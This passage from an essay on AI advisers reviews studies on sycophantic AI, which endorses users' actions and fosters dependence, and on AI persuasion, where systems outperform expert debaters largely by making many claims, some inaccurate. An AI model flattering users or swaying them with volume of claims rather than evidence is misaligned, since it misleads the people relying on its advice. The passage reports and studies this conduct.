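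Flattery from an AI adviser may also affect whom people ask for advice. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), AI models endorsed users' actions in about half of a set of personal conflicts in which human readers had not. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), people discussed personal problems with an AI system for three weeks. Those with a flattering system became nearly as inclined to seek advice from AI as from friends and family, largely because they felt understood. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants, however, found the more flattering version of their system less useful, so leaders who already like an agreeable system may not want one that agrees even more.

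### Persuasion without better evidence

A system can also persuade people without giving them better evidence. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments, covering nearly 19,000 text conversations. On British policy issues, the AI systems moved people's views by about 14 points on a 100-point scale, while debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of major international competitions moved them by about 8. AI also raised more than three times as much money for a charity as professional canvassers.

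Much of the advantage seems to come from making more claims. The systems made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to messages of human length, sent at human speed, they made about 12 and were no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching. Across the groups of humans and AI systems, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims for only 75%.

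The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether people felt that their partner had made things up. The number of claims that count as accurate depends on how they are scored. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), for example, a claim needed to score only above 50 out of 100 to count as accurate.

The researchers had told these systems to persuade, so the experiments do not show how a system with a sincere difference of opinion would behave. They show how the motive to persuade could fail to make an adviser look for evidence. In Che and Kartik's model, the adviser has to find hard evidence because the decision maker responds to nothing else. But if the chief engineer is swayed by the number of claims, a system trying to change her mind can write more of them instead of running a test.

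The effects also fade. Five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on people's views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This fading does little to protect a leader who decides on the day she gets the advice.
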